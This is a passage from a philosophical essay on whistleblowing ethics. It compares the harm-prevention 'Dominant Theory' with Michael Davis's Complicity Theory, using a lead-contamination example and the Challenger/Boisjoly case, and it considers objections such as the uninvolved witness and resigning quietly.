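The paradox of burden therefore fails for bystanders like the clerk, whom the theory can reasonably treat as having no duty, but if D5 is a necessary condition, it succeeds for employees like the chemist. The paradox's importance then depends on how many whistleblowers resemble the chemist. Davis thinks most do. In a passage that Oxford University Press quotes, he writes that whistleblowers "are generally deeply involved in the activity they reveal".

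### The paradox of missing harm

1. The theory justifies disclosure only if the organisation will do serious harm to the public.
2. Many disclosures reveal wrongs that threaten no further harm, either because the harm is over or because the wrong never did any.
3. So the theory does not justify those disclosures.
4. But many of them are justified.
5. So the theory leaves out many justified disclosures.

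A defender's best response is that there are not many such disclosures, because harm often continues or could recur after it seems to be over. Suppose the chemist discovers that managers deleted the lead readings five years ago, and that the town has since replaced its pipes, so nobody is drinking lead now. Parents who do not know their children were exposed still have no reason to have them tested, and the same managers may be checking the water in other towns. Similarly, the suicide attempt that Coward's managers asked about was over, but the understaffing could easily have led to another.

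Davis's main example is Boisjoly's testimony to the commission, which came too late to save the seven astronauts killed in the explosion. But NASA intended to fly the shuttle again, and an honest account of why the booster had failed could help to prevent a second disaster. This is the most natural way to develop Kline's charge that Davis misread the case. Davis considers whether the harm was that the commission's record was falsified, but answers that this is harm only in a sense so broad that it means little more than "moral wrong". That seems correct about the record itself, but engineers and officials use such records to decide what to fix, so a false one could get people killed.

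*Whistleblowing: What Have We Learned Since the Challenger?* raises a different doubt about the example, which is whether Boisjoly blew the whistle at all. His warning before the launch stayed within approved channels, and his later testimony went outside company channels but was legal. If neither was whistleblowing, neither can be an exception to a theory of whistleblowing. This reply is weaker, because an act can be legal and still be whistleblowing. Reporting Theranos to a state regulator was also legal, and it is a standard example of whistleblowing.

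The theory has more difficulty with wrongs that never did any harm. Managers might secretly read their staff's private messages for years without acting on them or telling anyone, so that the staff lose no money, sleep or promotions. Many people would still think an employee in the IT department could rightly expose the practice once the managers had refused to stop.

If "harm" keeps its ordinary meaning, the theory does not cover the IT employee. A defender could count violations of people's rights as harm, so that D1 covers the messages. Davis's remark about the Challenger record applies to this reply too. If every serious wrong counts as a harm, "harm" just means "wrong", and the theory no longer explains disclosure by the prevention of harm.

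A more straightforward reply would be to rewrite D1 to cover serious wrongs as well as serious harms. *When Should You Blow the Whistle?* describes whistleblowers as intending, or at least claiming to intend, to prevent "something bad that would otherwise occur", which is broad enough to include reading private messages. The revised theory would still be about prevention, and people plausibly have some duty to prevent serious injustice when they easily can. But it would need a new account of how serious a harmless wrong must be to outweigh a promise of confidentiality.

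Even this revision leaves out wrongs that are entirely in the past. Suppose a charity faked an audit ten years ago to win a grant, everyone involved has left, and the charity spent the money well. An accountant who finds the old files has nothing to prevent. There may still be a reason to tell the funder, because the funder has a claim to know how it came to give the money. A defender could reply that the accountant would not be a whistleblower, since Boot's entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes whistleblowers as aiming to end a harmful policy. But the accountant would still be revealing an employer's secrets and hurting blameless colleagues, which needs a justification whatever we call it.

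The paradox of missing harm therefore still applies, but to fewer cases than Davis needs. It is hard to think of many wrongs that are over, leave no victims who need help, were committed by people who can't repeat them, and are still worth risking a career to expose. Ongoing harmless wrongs are probably more common, and the theory covers those only if its defenders rewrite D1.

### The paradox of failure

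1. Employees have a duty to disclose only if they have good reason to believe that disclosure will probably prevent the harm.
2. Disclosures seldom prevent the harm.
3. So employees seldom have good reason to believe that theirs will.
4. So employees seldom have a duty to disclose.
5. But many whistleblowers did have a duty, so the theory is wrong about them.

Researchers who study whistleblowing tend to be pessimistic about its results. Martin and Rifkin (2004), in *The dynamics of employee dissent*, call it "rarely successful" and say it usually leads to disaster for the whistleblower. Henschke, in *Why Would I Be a Whistleblower?*, writes more cautiously that it typically requires significant sacrifice and may not bring about any significant change. The HomeFirst whistleblower also achieved little, though one person's experience is weak evidence of how often whistleblowing succeeds.

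By contrast, *Whistleblowing and research integrity* surveys scientists, mostly American, who overcame retaliation and made a difference. The cases were chosen because they succeeded, so the survey can't show how common success is. Successful disclosures may also be easy to miss. If a regulator quietly makes a company fix a brake before anyone crashes, newspapers have no disaster to cover, and few people will hear that someone spoke up.

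Even if only one disclosure in ten prevented the harm, it would not follow that employees seldom have good reason to expect success, because they can know things about their own case that make success more likely than average. Similarly, most job applicants are rejected, but an applicant whom the manager has phoned to agree on a salary has good reason to expect an offer.

For example, 100 disclosures might include ten in which the employee has copies of the key documents and a regulator is already investigating the company. If six of those ten succeed and only four of the other 90 do, the overall success rate is 10%, but employees in the first group have a 60% chance and satisfy D5's requirement about success. Kline's charge of misunderstanding is most convincing here, because the theory requires good reason to expect success in the case at hand, and a low average for all disclosures does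 not rule that out.

Employees may find it hard to tell which group they are in. *The Whistleblowing Paradox* (Ames and Jamal, 2026) describes a financial services firm whose anonymous reporting system had several channels, legal protections and executive support. Eighteen months after it began, few people were using it, and an audit had found misconduct that should have come to light much earlier. Although this system was internal, other kinds of channel can also look good on paper and fail, so employees would do better to judge a channel by what happened to earlier reports.

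Some whistleblowers are unlikely to succeed however carefully they choose a channel. Under D5, the word "probably" means they have no duty to blow the whistle, even when many lives are at stake. They could have a duty if D5 instead weighed the chance of success together with the size of the harm. An employee with the same odds of stopping a small overcharge would still have no duty to risk a career over it, which seems correct. The paradox of failure is therefore the weakest of the three. It shows that D5 is badly worded, but it gives little reason to abandon the principle that people should prevent serious harm when they reasonably can.

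### What a merely sufficient theory can explain

A defender has a quicker answer to all three paradoxes. If the conditions are only sufficient, a justified disclosure that prevents no harm does not refute them, because disclosure can also be justified on other grounds. To refute the claim that D1 to D3 are enough for permission, Davis would need an example of an employee who met all three conditions and still acted wrongly.

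The logic is correct, but Davis himself reads the conditions this way, so his paradoxes are better understood as a complaint that the theory explains too little. In a town where it hardly ever rains and nearly everyone owns a sprinkler, a theory that mentions only rain would be true but would explain the wet lawns poorly.

The quick answer also undermines one attraction of the Dominant Theory, its separation of permission from duty. The theory can separate them only if D4 and D5 are *necessary* for the duty. If they are merely sufficient, an employee whose case doesn't meet them may still have a duty to speak. Davis makes a similar complaint, that the theory has trouble explaining how whistleblowing can be permissible without being required. Defenders must either treat D4 and D5 as necessary and face the paradox of burden, or give up the claim that employees whose cases don't meet them have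 no duty.

De George's phrase "rule of thumb" again suggests a compromise, in which failing D5 makes a duty unlikely but does not rule it out. This works for the payroll clerk but less well for the chemist, because a rule of thumb should get the usual cases right. The chemist's case is the usual one if, as Davis believes, most whistleblowers helped with the wrong they reveal.

The theory still explains why an employee with strong evidence, a responsive regulator and effective legal protection ought to speak up about a serious danger, even one they had no part in creating.

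A theory of disclosure also doesn't have to cover every case by itself. Ceva and Bocchiola distinguish disclosure as a last resort from disclosure as an ordinary duty, and argue that the two approaches are useful together. One could similarly accept that employees sometimes have to disclose to prevent harm and sometimes because of what they themselves have done. Davis leaves room for this, because he proposes that complicity justifies "(most)" whistleblowing. Even if he is right about the chemist, a clerk with good evidence, a secure job and no part in the deletions may still have a duty to report them, and the Dominant Theory explains why.

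## The Complicity Theory: six conditions for a duty to disclose

Davis builds his theory around people like the chemist who signed the false reports. The Dominant Theory leaves out their part in the wrong. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, he says that employees must reveal what they know to the public or a suitable representative of it when six conditions are met.

- **C1.** What the employee would reveal comes from their work for the organisation.
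- **C2.** The employee is a voluntary member of the organisation.
- **C3.** The employee believes that the organisation, though legitimate, is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing.
- **C4.** The employee believes that their work for the organisation will contribute, more or less directly, to the wrong if (but not only if) they do not publicly reveal what they know.
- **C5.** The employee is justified in holding the beliefs in C3 and C4.
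- **C6.** Those beliefs are true.

Small changes to this wording matter. Kenyon's paraphrase of Davis's 2012 encyclopedia entry omits the word "serious" from C3, so it would oblige people to expose petty wrongs. Her C4 also requires the employee to believe that the problem will probably continue if they do not report it. That is close to requiring them to predict that reporting would help, the kind of forecast Davis wanted to avoid. C4 as worded above concerns only what the employee's own work will contribute to.

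### Whom each condition leaves out

C1 excludes outside investigators, such as a reporter who learns what the chemist knows by sampling the town's tap water rather than by working for the firm. It also excludes a chemist who hears at a party that a neighbour's bank is laundering money. The Dominant Theory has no such condition, because someone trying to prevent harm has the same reason to act wherever the information came from.

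Conscripts and prisoners don't meet C2 because they don't serve voluntarily. An army conscript who finds an officer selling medical supplies may have good reason to report it, but the reason can't be that they chose to serve. "Voluntary" can't mean free of financial pressure, or C2 would excuse nearly everyone who has rent to pay. It more clearly excuses a worker whose employer has locked up their passport.

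C3 leaves out trivial wrongs, such as a laboratory director claiming a few extra miles of travel expenses. But it covers serious wrongs that do no harm, so an IT employee whose managers secretly read the staff's private messages can meet C3 even if nobody loses anything by it.

C4 excludes colleagues whose work does not contribute to the wrong, such as a payroll clerk who happens to see the deleted readings. The phrase "more or less directly" makes the clerk's exclusion debatable, because the clerk pays the managers who delete the readings. But if paying wages counted as contributing to whatever the recipients did at work, hardly anyone in a company would be excluded. The theory is more plausible if it requires a closer contribution, such as the chemist's signature.

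A technician who believes the laboratory director is faking results, but whose only reason is dislike of the director, fails C5 even if the belief is true. C6 excludes people who are sincere and careful but wrong. Suppose the chemist sees high readings vanish from the database and reasonably suspects a cover-up, but the director moved them to another file after finding that the instrument was faulty. The chemist has no duty to disclose, because there is no wrongdoing to contribute to.

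Philosophers have traditionally analysed knowledge as justified true belief, so C3 to C6 together require, roughly, that the employee *know* that the organisation is doing serious wrong and that their own work will contribute to it. An employee deciding what to do cannot check C6 separately, since people who justifiably believe something also take it to be true. C6 matters mostly when others judge the decision afterwards. It is also less restrictive than D1, because under C6 the mistaken chemist merely lacks this particular duty, while D1, if it is a necessary condition, denies a mistaken employee even permission to speak.

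### "Though legitimate" and "if (but not only if)"

The word "legitimate" in C3 limits the theory to cases where disclosure needs a special justification. A member of a drug gang has no duty of confidentiality to outweigh, so we don't need a special theory to explain why they may go to the police. But members of a legitimate organisation usually have good reason to keep its secrets and follow its instructions. The water-testing firm does useful work, and the chemist was right to join it and to trust it until the deletions began. Some organisations are hard to classify, such as an investment firm that was honest for ten years and has been a fraud for the last two. This is a minor problem for the theory, because the investment firm's employees have at least as much reason to speak out as the chemist does.

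In C4, "if (but not only if)" means that the employee's silence is enough for their work to contribute to the wrong, but that the work might contribute to it even after the employee speaks. Suppose the chemist calls the regulator, the regulator does nothing, and the managers keep showing the signed reports to the town council. The chemist's work is still helping to deceive the council. If the wording were "if and only if", the chemist would have had a duty to call only if the call would have stopped this, so an employee would have to predict whether disclosure would work.

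This wording avoids the forecast, but it does not make clear what the call changes if the chemist's signature goes on deceiving people afterward. Davis answers that the call ends the chemist's complicity, because the chemist is no longer a silent partner in the wrong. That answer works only if complicity involves more than having an effect.

### The duty not to take part

Jing (2024) writes in *Speaking Truth to Power?* that Davis's view rests on two moral claims: complicity in wrongdoing is itself wrong, whatever the consequences of the wrongdoing, and everyone has a general duty to avoid doing wrong. Employees must therefore disclose their organisation's wrongdoing if that is how they can avoid being complicit in it. By contrast, Jing describes the harm-based justification as a form of consequentialism, the view that the results of acts make them right or wrong.

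A duty not to do wrong can require large sacrifices. A lorry driver who learns that they are carrying toxic waste to be dumped in a river has to stop driving, even if the firm will fire them for it.

Refusing to drive may be enough for the lorry driver, but the chemist's work is already done. If the chemist resigns and says nothing, the signed reports stay on file and the council keeps relying on them. C4 is about what the employee's work *will* contribute to, so a quiet resignation does not always end the duty.

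These features let the theory answer all three of Davis's paradoxes. None of the six conditions depends on how much the employee would suffer, so a whistleblower who suffered badly may still have had a duty, and the paradox of burden does not arise. The paradox of missing harm does not arise either, because C3 requires only a wrong, not a harm. If the IT employee maintains the software that managers use to read private messages, the employee has a duty to disclose even though the practice injures nobody. The theory also avoids the paradox of failure because the employee does not have to expect disclosure to succeed; a chemist whom the regulator ignores has still stopped helping to keep the secret.

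The theory applies to some past wrongs, but not all. In the earlier example, an accountant discovers that a charity faked an audit ten years ago to win a grant. Finding the file does not make the accountant complicit, but preparing a new grant application that relies on the old audit would, because that work would continue the deception.

Davis's list has no equivalent of D2 and D3, the Dominant Theory's requirements that employees report internally first. A successful internal report can still make C4 false. If the chemist persuades the board to withdraw the false reports and tell the council, the chemist's work will no longer contribute to any deception. An employee who has good reason to expect this result should usually try the board first, because it is hard to justify believing that one's work *will* contribute to the wrong while an easy internal remedy is available. The list also has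 no equivalent of D4, which requires evidence that would convince an impartial observer. C5 requires grounds that justify the employee's own belief, and these may be weaker.

The six conditions specify only when disclosure is obligatory. Anything obligatory is also permissible, so employees who meet all six may disclose, but the theory gives no test of permission for everyone else. The payroll clerk, for example, fails C4, and C1 to C6 do not settle whether a clerk who calls the regulator anyway acts admirably or breaks a promise without adequate reason. Davis complained that the Dominant Theory has trouble explaining how disclosure can be permissible without being required, but his own conditions do not explain it either. To judge the clerk, one needs D1 to D3 or some other principle.

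### What makes someone complicit

Donohue (2021), in *A Deliberative Conception of Moral Complicity*, takes complicity to mean bearing some moral responsibility for another person's wrong, unless one has an excuse or a justification. The complicit person is usually less responsible than the wrongdoer, but may still owe the victims an apology or reparation. Their responsibility does not reduce the wrongdoer's, so if the chemist is partly responsible for deceiving the council, the managers are no less responsible for it.

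Philosophers disagree about what creates this responsibility. On causal accounts, the complicit person has contributed to the wrong, perhaps by making it more likely. *What is complicity?* presents Chiara Lepora's causal account, on which complicity requires an act that "potentially contributes to the wrongdoing of others in some causal way". On participation accounts, the complicit person must intend to take part. The chemist who reluctantly signs false reports under pressure fits the causal account better, because the signature helps to deceive the council even though the chemist may not want it to be deceived.

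Contributing to a harm is not enough to make someone blameworthy. *What is complicity?* gives the example of a researcher who develops a better facial recognition algorithm. She contributes to the harm others later do with it but may not be blameworthy, perhaps because she could not have known what they would do. Similarly, a chemist who signed accurate reports that managers later altered has contributed to the deception but is not yet at fault. Once the chemist learns about the alteration, staying silent is a choice to let the signature go on misleading people. C3 to C5 build this knowledge requirement into Davis's theory.

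Whether silence *by itself* can make someone complicit is more controversial. According to *What is complicity?*, failing to report a crime is complicit if the criminals commit another because they know nobody will report them. The silence then contributes causally to the second crime. If the managers would have deleted the readings whatever the payroll clerk did, the clerk's silence does not contribute to the deletion.

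Donohue thinks silence can make someone complicit even when it makes no difference to what happens. In her example, a student named Agatha tells her roommate Brianna that she plans to cheat in an exam. Brianna nods along without objecting, and Agatha would have cheated even if Brianna had objected. Donohue argues that Brianna is complicit because she failed in a duty to talk honestly with Agatha about what Agatha should do. She extends the idea to conduct, arguing that someone who drives a robber to a bank expresses that the robbery is permissible by acting as though it were.

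Donohue considers the reply that Brianna is responsible only for her own failure to speak, not for the cheating. This reply is attractive in Brianna's case because her nod is a small failing and the exam is Agatha's own business. It is much less attractive for the chemist, who did more than listen.

Davis's C4 is narrower than Donohue's view because it requires the employee's *work* to contribute to the wrong. Silence is sometimes part of that work, though. A safety inspector's job is to report dangers, so an inspector who says nothing is in effect reporting that there are none. An inspector's silence can therefore meet C4 even when a payroll clerk's does not.

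Neither kind of account fully supports Davis's theory. A purely causal account explains how the chemist became complicit, but not how a call to a regulator who does nothing could end the complicity, since the signature has the same effects as before. Donohue's view helps explain this, because by calling, the chemist stops acting as though the deception were acceptable. But a frank conversation with the managers might achieve that too, so Donohue's view does not explain why the chemist has to tell anyone outside the firm. The best explanation probably combines the two. The chemist's signature gave the council a false belief, so the chemist owes the council a correction, and a private objection to the managers does not provide one. Once the chemist has given the correction to someone who acts for the public, the remaining fault lies with people who ignore it.

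Following instructions does not always remove a subordinate's responsibility. If it did, nobody below the top of an organisation could be complicit in what it ordered. The defence of obedience is most serious for civil servants, and Boot (2019), in *Obligatory whistleblowing*, examines whether complicity can give them a duty to disclose. On the view that Boot discusses, civil servants owe their superiors strict obedience and should not let their own moral beliefs influence their work. Some obedience of this kind has a good democratic justification, because voters did not choose the civil servants. Employees of a private firm have a weaker claim to the defence, because their managers' instructions have no backing from an electorate.

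### The Challenger explosion

Davis tests his theory on the case of Roger Boisjoly, the Morton Thiokol engineer. Each of the shuttle's booster rockets consisted of segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. Texas A&M University's *The Space Shuttle Challenger Disaster* traces the trouble to 1977, when Thiokol found that the joints opened slightly under pressure. In 1981 its engineers discovered that gas was eroding the O-rings in flight. The worst leak came in January 1985, during a launch in unusually cold weather, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C).

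Boisjoly had more than 25 years' experience in aerospace, according to the Online Ethics Center's *Roger Boisjoly*. Six months before the disaster he wrote a memo warning that seals might fail in the cold. Physics Today's *National newspapers remember the late rocket engineer Roger Boisjoly* quotes his prediction of "a catastrophe of the highest order, loss of human life". Thiokol had set up a task force on the seals, partly on his recommendation, but paperwork, slow procurement and the rush to launch delayed its work.

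On the evening of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers and managers held a teleconference with NASA about the next morning's launch. The forecast was 26°F (−3°C), which would put the O-rings at about 29°F. The engineers wanted to wait until the O-rings reached at least 53°F. As Michigan Public (2026) recounts, Thiokol's executives agreed at first, and the company officially recommended against launching. A NASA manager called the data inconclusive, and Thiokol asked for a private break to review it. During that break Jerald Mason, a senior executive, told the vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

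Thiokol then reversed its advice and told NASA that its "engineering assessment" was to launch. According to Texas A&M University, managers had drafted this advice without the engineers, who would not sign it. The Los Angeles Times' *Reassessment of Role* reported that Allan McDonald, who ran the booster project and was with NASA's managers in Florida, also refused to sign the launch papers. The next morning another engineer, Bob Ebeling, beat his hands on the dashboard as he drove to work, saying that everyone was going to die. Challenger broke apart just over a minute after liftoff, killing its crew of seven.

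President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former Secretary of State, to investigate the Challenger disaster. Boisjoly describes what followed in an account that the Online Ethics Center published. Before a closed hearing on 14 February, company lawyers advised the witnesses to answer only yes or no and volunteer nothing. Boisjoly, McDonald and a colleague, Arnie Thompson, ignored this advice. In *Post-Disaster Treatment*, Boisjoly recalls that about five days later he answered a commission member's question by handing over a packet of his memos and activity reports. On 25 February he testified in public and contradicted a Thiokol manager who had said that not all the engineers opposed the launch.

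### Boisjoly's testimony, condition by condition

Boisjoly clearly met C1. The memos were his own, and he knew about the joints because Thiokol paid him to work on them.

He also met C2, because he had chosen to work for Thiokol. Texas A&M University's teaching notes point out that he had a family to support and, at his age, little prospect of another job if the company fired him. His employment was still voluntary, even though these circumstances made it hard to leave.

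The wrong relevant to C3 is the attempt to mislead the commission, which was still going on in February. The launch was over by then, and nothing Boisjoly said could stop his work from contributing to it. He thought it "unconscionable" that managers at Thiokol and NASA would not tell the whole truth. Misleading an official inquiry into seven deaths is a serious wrong, and Thiokol was a legitimate company, so his belief satisfies C3.

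Boisjoly's stated reason for objecting fits Davis's theory less well. He wanted the whole truth told so that the shuttle program could go ahead "with proper corrective measures". That reason is about preventing another accident, which is central to the Dominant Theory. On the Complicity Theory, he had a duty to disclose whether or not he acted from fear of being complicit, and people often do their duty for other reasons. But his account isn't evidence that complicity was his main concern.

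C4 is the most interesting condition here because Boisjoly had opposed the launch and had told no lies. He contributed his expertise, spending hours explaining to managers how the joints worked, thinking that this would help the investigation. He later concluded that they had been using him, and that his explanations had made them "appear to be very knowledgeable about the joints". The managers' account was more believable because it included accurate details from the company's expert on seals. If he had answered only yes or no, as the lawyers wanted, his work would have continued to support that account.

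By his own account, though, Boisjoly realised this only after the meeting at which he handed over the memos. C4 requires the employee to *believe* that their work will contribute to the wrong, so he may not have met it when he gave the commission the memos, his most important evidence. He had met it by the time he testified in public six days later. The theory therefore gives him a clear duty to testify on 25 February but not to hand over the memos, though handing them over seems more important. *Whistleblowing: What Have We Learned Since the Challenger?* quotes him as saying that the memos changed "the whole complexion of the investigation", because the commission could no longer look only at technical causes. Davis could reply that Boisjoly must already have suspected how the managers were using his help, or that merely following the lawyers' advice would have been a contribution. Either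 reply is plausible, but the first goes beyond what Boisjoly wrote.

He had good grounds for his beliefs, as C5 requires. He had taken part in the teleconference, and he said he was the only person with notes made during the crucial meeting. He had also heard managers give technical explanations he knew were wrong. The lawyers' advice is weaker evidence of a cover-up, because lawyers often tell honest witnesses to say as little as possible.

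C6 is harder to settle. The commission concluded that a seal had failed in a booster joint, and *NASA Virtue Ethics* says that Boisjoly's testimony indicated that top managers at both organisations had known about problems with the O-rings. Boisjoly also reports that commission members agreed with him that a later NASA analysis played down the effect of the cold. But much of the evidence that managers were deliberately misleading anyone comes from Boisjoly, who was in a bitter dispute with them. One manager, Joe Kilminster, told him that they were each entitled to express an opinion about the data. If Kilminster believed his own version, he was mistaken and perhaps careless, but not a liar. The company could still have wronged the public by trying to keep Boisjoly's version from being heard, which is probably the safest ground for saying that Boisjoly met C6.

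Under the Complicity Theory, Boisjoly had to testify truthfully whatever happened to him afterwards, even if he foresaw all of his losses. An executive scolded him for making the company's problems public, and the company secretly kept him away from NASA while telling him how important he was to the redesign. He left work that July and went onto disability pay at 60% of his salary. The American Association for the Advancement of Science later gave him a prize for his conduct. Under the Dominant Theory, one would have to ask whether he could foresee his losses and whether they were reasonable.

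The theory gives a stranger result for the night before the launch. Thiokol had presented a management decision as an engineering assessment, and its engineers' work made that claim believable. The NASA officials who waived temperature limits during the countdown did not know that the teleconference had taken place, so a phone call might have informed them. An engineer who believed that the company was doing serious moral wrong, and that his work was contributing to it, would have had a duty to make that call. But Boisjoly later said that he and the other engineers in Utah accepted the decision once it had been made. If they thought it was a terrible mistake but not a moral wrong, they did not meet C3 and so had no duty under this theory to warn anyone else, even though they feared that seven people were about to die.

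## Objections to the Complicity Theory

Davis's theory can excuse the Utah engineers from warning anyone else because its conditions, C1 to C6, concern the employee's relation to a wrong and contain almost nothing about the people it hurts. Several objections are based on this omission, but not all of them succeed.

### Why governments protect whistleblowers

Governments and the public encourage and protect whistleblowers even though disclosure can damage a company's reputation, put its staff out of work and lose its shareholders money. According to Kline, the Complicity Theory's "fundamental failure" is that it cannot explain this.

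1. The public accepts these losses only because it expects something worth more in return.
2. Preventing serious harm can be worth that much to the public.
3. Ending an employee's complicity mainly benefits the employee.
4. So harm prevention explains the protection, and complicity does not.

The reward for Bradley Birkenfeld, the Swiss bank whistleblower, supports Kline. Birkenfeld had helped clients evade American taxes, and the United States government imprisoned him for it but also paid him. American tax law ties such awards to the money recovered and allows the government to pay less to someone who planned the fraud. These rules make sense as a way to buy information that helps stop tax evasion, but it is hard to see how they are meant to free bankers from complicity.

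Davis can reply that his theory is about what an employee must do, and that a government may have different reasons for protecting people who do it. Courts, for example, protect witnesses because they need testimony to convict criminals, but that isn't why a witness should tell the truth. I find this reply convincing as far as it goes, because a theory of duty doesn't also have to explain why the law protects whistleblowers.

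Kline's point is harder to answer when someone has to justify the disclosure to the people it hurts. Suppose the chemist expects the regulator to do nothing but calls anyway, and the firm's receptionist loses her job because of the bad publicity. "I would have been complicit otherwise" is a poor justification to give her if the call helped nobody else. The theory avoids the paradox of failure by not requiring that disclosure be likely to work, but this leaves the chemist without a better one to offer her.

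### The employee who only knows

A soil analyst at the water-testing firm opens a misfiled folder and finds proof that managers are concealing lead contamination in a primary school's water. The analyst has never worked on water samples. The chemist who signed the false reports has the same folder, and either of them could safely send it to the regulator that afternoon. C4 gives only the chemist a duty to do so, although the children are in the same danger and an email from the analyst would help them just as much.

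Davis's easiest reply is that C1 to C6 describe one source of duty among others. He claims only that complicity justifies most whistleblowing, so he can agree that the analyst has a duty to prevent harm. But then he needs something like the Dominant Theory for every employee in the analyst's position. There could be many such employees in a large organisation, where people often hear about a danger from another team.

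He could instead argue that the analyst is complicit, perhaps because honest work on soil makes the firm's water reports more believable. But if C4 included contributions that remote, it would cover the whole staff.

Silence might be enough to make the analyst complicit, but this would not help Davis, who needs complicity to explain where the duty to report comes from. In *Silence as complicity and action as silence*, Donohue holds that someone who knows a colleague is sexually harassing students has an obligation to report it, and that failing to do so makes them complicit in the harassment. This seems right, and it would extend to the analyst. But Donohue's bystander is complicit because they already had a duty to report, so that duty must come from something other than complicity.

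The case of the uninvolved witness therefore seems to me a decisive objection to complicity as a complete theory of whistleblowing. But it does not count against the claim that the chemist has an additional reason to speak, and may have to accept a larger loss than the analyst would.

### Leaving quietly

If the point of disclosure is to stop contributing to a wrong, resigning appears to achieve this without breaking any promise of confidentiality. The wording of C2 makes this problem worse because it applies to someone who *is* a voluntary member of the organisation. Read literally, C2 no longer covers an employee who resigns or is fired, so a company could remove an employee's duty to expose its wrongdoing by firing them.

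The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly objects that Davis's account covers only current insiders, which implies that Jeffrey Wigand and Edward Snowden were not whistleblowers. Wigand is the better example because he spoke publicly about the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, where he had been head of research, only after it fired him in 1993. Snowden still worked for a National Security Agency contractor when he gave journalists the agency's documents, so whether the objection applies to him depends on whether contractors count as insiders. However, C1 to C6 determine only who has a duty to disclose, so at most they imply that Wigand had no duty of this kind, not that he was not a whistleblower. Even that is an odd result, given what he knew about cigarettes.

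Davis has a good answer for people like the chemist, whose signed reports keep misleading the council after the chemist resigns. This answer requires extending C2 to people who were voluntary members when they did the work, but that change looks harmless.

Other contributions end when the employee leaves. Suppose a technician recalibrates the firm's instruments every Monday, and so helps produce the readings that managers falsify. The technician resigns, and a week later a replacement is doing the calibration. C4 is now false of the technician, who still knows about the lead but, on the complicity theory, has no duty to disclose it. The town is worse off because someone who might have objected has left.

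A defender might say that the technician owes the town something for the two years of calibrations already done. This is plausible, and it explains why a quiet exit can look like running away. But C4 concerns only what an employee's work *will* contribute to, so this reply relies on a separate duty to repair past wrongs. A duty of repair also makes results matter again, since a correction that reaches nobody repairs very little.

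### Whose interests the duty serves

Some people find the theory self-absorbed. If a chemist learns that children are drinking water contaminated with lead, the chemist's reason for calling the regulator is, according to the theory, to avoid complicity. They think a decent person would be worrying about the children.

This is unfair to Davis. A duty can apply specifically to me because of what I am doing and still be owed to someone else. My reason not to steal my neighbour's bicycle is that it would wrong my neighbour, not that it would spoil my record. Similarly, the chemist's signature wrongs the people who rely on it, and the chemist can stop signing out of concern for them.

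The objection is more troublesome when ending one's own part and helping the victims require different actions. Suppose that if the chemist calls the regulator today, the managers will destroy the original readings and the regulator will drop the case. If the chemist instead signs two more monthly reports while copying the files, the regulator will probably be able to shut the scheme down for good. The residents would presumably prefer the second plan. But the chemist would knowingly deceive them for two more months, and Davis's principle counts against that regardless of the good it does.

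Davis could point out that C1 to C6 set no deadline, so the chemist who plans to disclose in two months can still meet the duty. This permits the delay but gives no reason to prefer it. The conditions also give little guidance on whom to tell. The chemist must inform the public or a suitable representative of it, and a regulator known to lose files might technically qualify. To choose a good time and recipient, the chemist must ask what would protect people, which is the central question in the Dominant Theory.

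### Losing everything, and skipping the board

None of the six conditions concerns what disclosure will do to the employee, so taken at face value they would require someone to accept bankruptcy, divorce and a breakdown to stop making a minor contribution to a serious wrong. Setting no limit on the sacrifice required is less strange in a theory of complicity than in a theory of rescue, but even duties not to harm others have some limit. For example, we don't usually condemn a bank clerk who opens the safe for a man with a gun.

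The size of the contribution ought to matter as well. The chemist who certifies false readings and the trainee who sticks labels on the bottles both contribute to the deception, and if the trainee's part is direct enough to satisfy C4, the conditions treat them alike. Criticizing a different theory, Santoro (2023) argues in *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption* that people in a hierarchy differ in their power to counteract unjust practices, and that different contributory roles carry different degrees of responsibility. The point applies equally well to Davis. He could accept it by requiring a greater sacrifice from employees who contribute more, and when the wrong is more serious. The chemist might then have to risk a career, while the trainee would perhaps risk only an awkward conversation.

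That amendment would bring back part of the paradox of burden. Some whistleblowers who suffered terribly would have had no duty to blow the whistle, as under D5. I don't think this should bother Davis much, because it would now be true only of people who played a small part.

Critics can also object that the theory lets an employee go to a newspaper before telling the board. An employee who has good reason to expect the board to fix the problem does not meet C5, and so has no duty to go outside yet. An employee who has no idea what the board would do also fails to meet C5 and has no duty to disclose, but the conditions do not require the employee to find out. This gives the employee an easy excuse for doing nothing, which is odd for such a demanding theory.

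The obvious repair is to add a seventh condition, that the employee has no less damaging way to stop contributing to the wrong. This would require most employees to go to the board first, and it fits the reason disclosure needs justifying, which is that nobody should break a promise of confidentiality unnecessarily. But resigning is usually less damaging to the firm than talking to a regulator, so the new condition would usually excuse employees from disclosing if they could end their contribution by leaving. Davis can require internal reporting first without excusing these employees only if he also explains what leaving fails to do, which again seems to require a duty to repair the wrong or to prevent harm.

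### When the employee might be wrong

Employees cannot confirm from their own position that C6 is met, so they cannot be certain they have the duty. A chemist who discloses on excellent evidence may learn a year later that there was never a duty to disclose.

Many ordinary duties depend on facts we could be wrong about. If I borrowed £50 from you, I have to pay it back, even though my memory of borrowing it could be mistaken. I act on the best evidence I have, and if it turns out I owed you nothing, I have made an innocent error. But the chemist's error hurts a firm that did nothing wrong, and the complicity theory offers no separate permission to blow the whistle. D1 to D3 do not provide that permission either if D1 requires the harm to be real.

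Dropping C6 would give the careful but mistaken chemist a duty to speak. But a person cannot be complicit in a wrong that nobody is committing, so the underlying duty would have to become one of not taking an unreasonable *risk* of complicity. That seems to me an improvement, but it makes C5 harder to defend. Suppose the chemist thinks there is a one in three chance that the deleted readings were genuine. The chemist can't justifiably believe that the firm is deceiving anyone, so C5 fails and there is no duty at all, even though most of us would think that a one in three chance of helping to poison a school calls for some action. Requiring a justified belief sets the same threshold for every wrong, when it would be more sensible to require less confidence as the possible wrong gets worse.

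### Brenkert on position and integrity

George Brenkert bases the duty to blow the whistle on the employee's position instead of their contribution to the wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he derives it from a duty to prevent wrongdoing, which combines Davis's interest in wrongs with De George's interest in prevention. Since not everybody has to prevent every wrong, Brenkert (2010), in *Whistle-blowing, moral integrity, and organizational ethics*, uses a principle of positional responsibility to identify who must act. Roughly, a person has a responsibility to report a significant wrong when they know something that others don't, have a privileged relation to the organisation through which the wrong occurs, and nobody else is putting it right.

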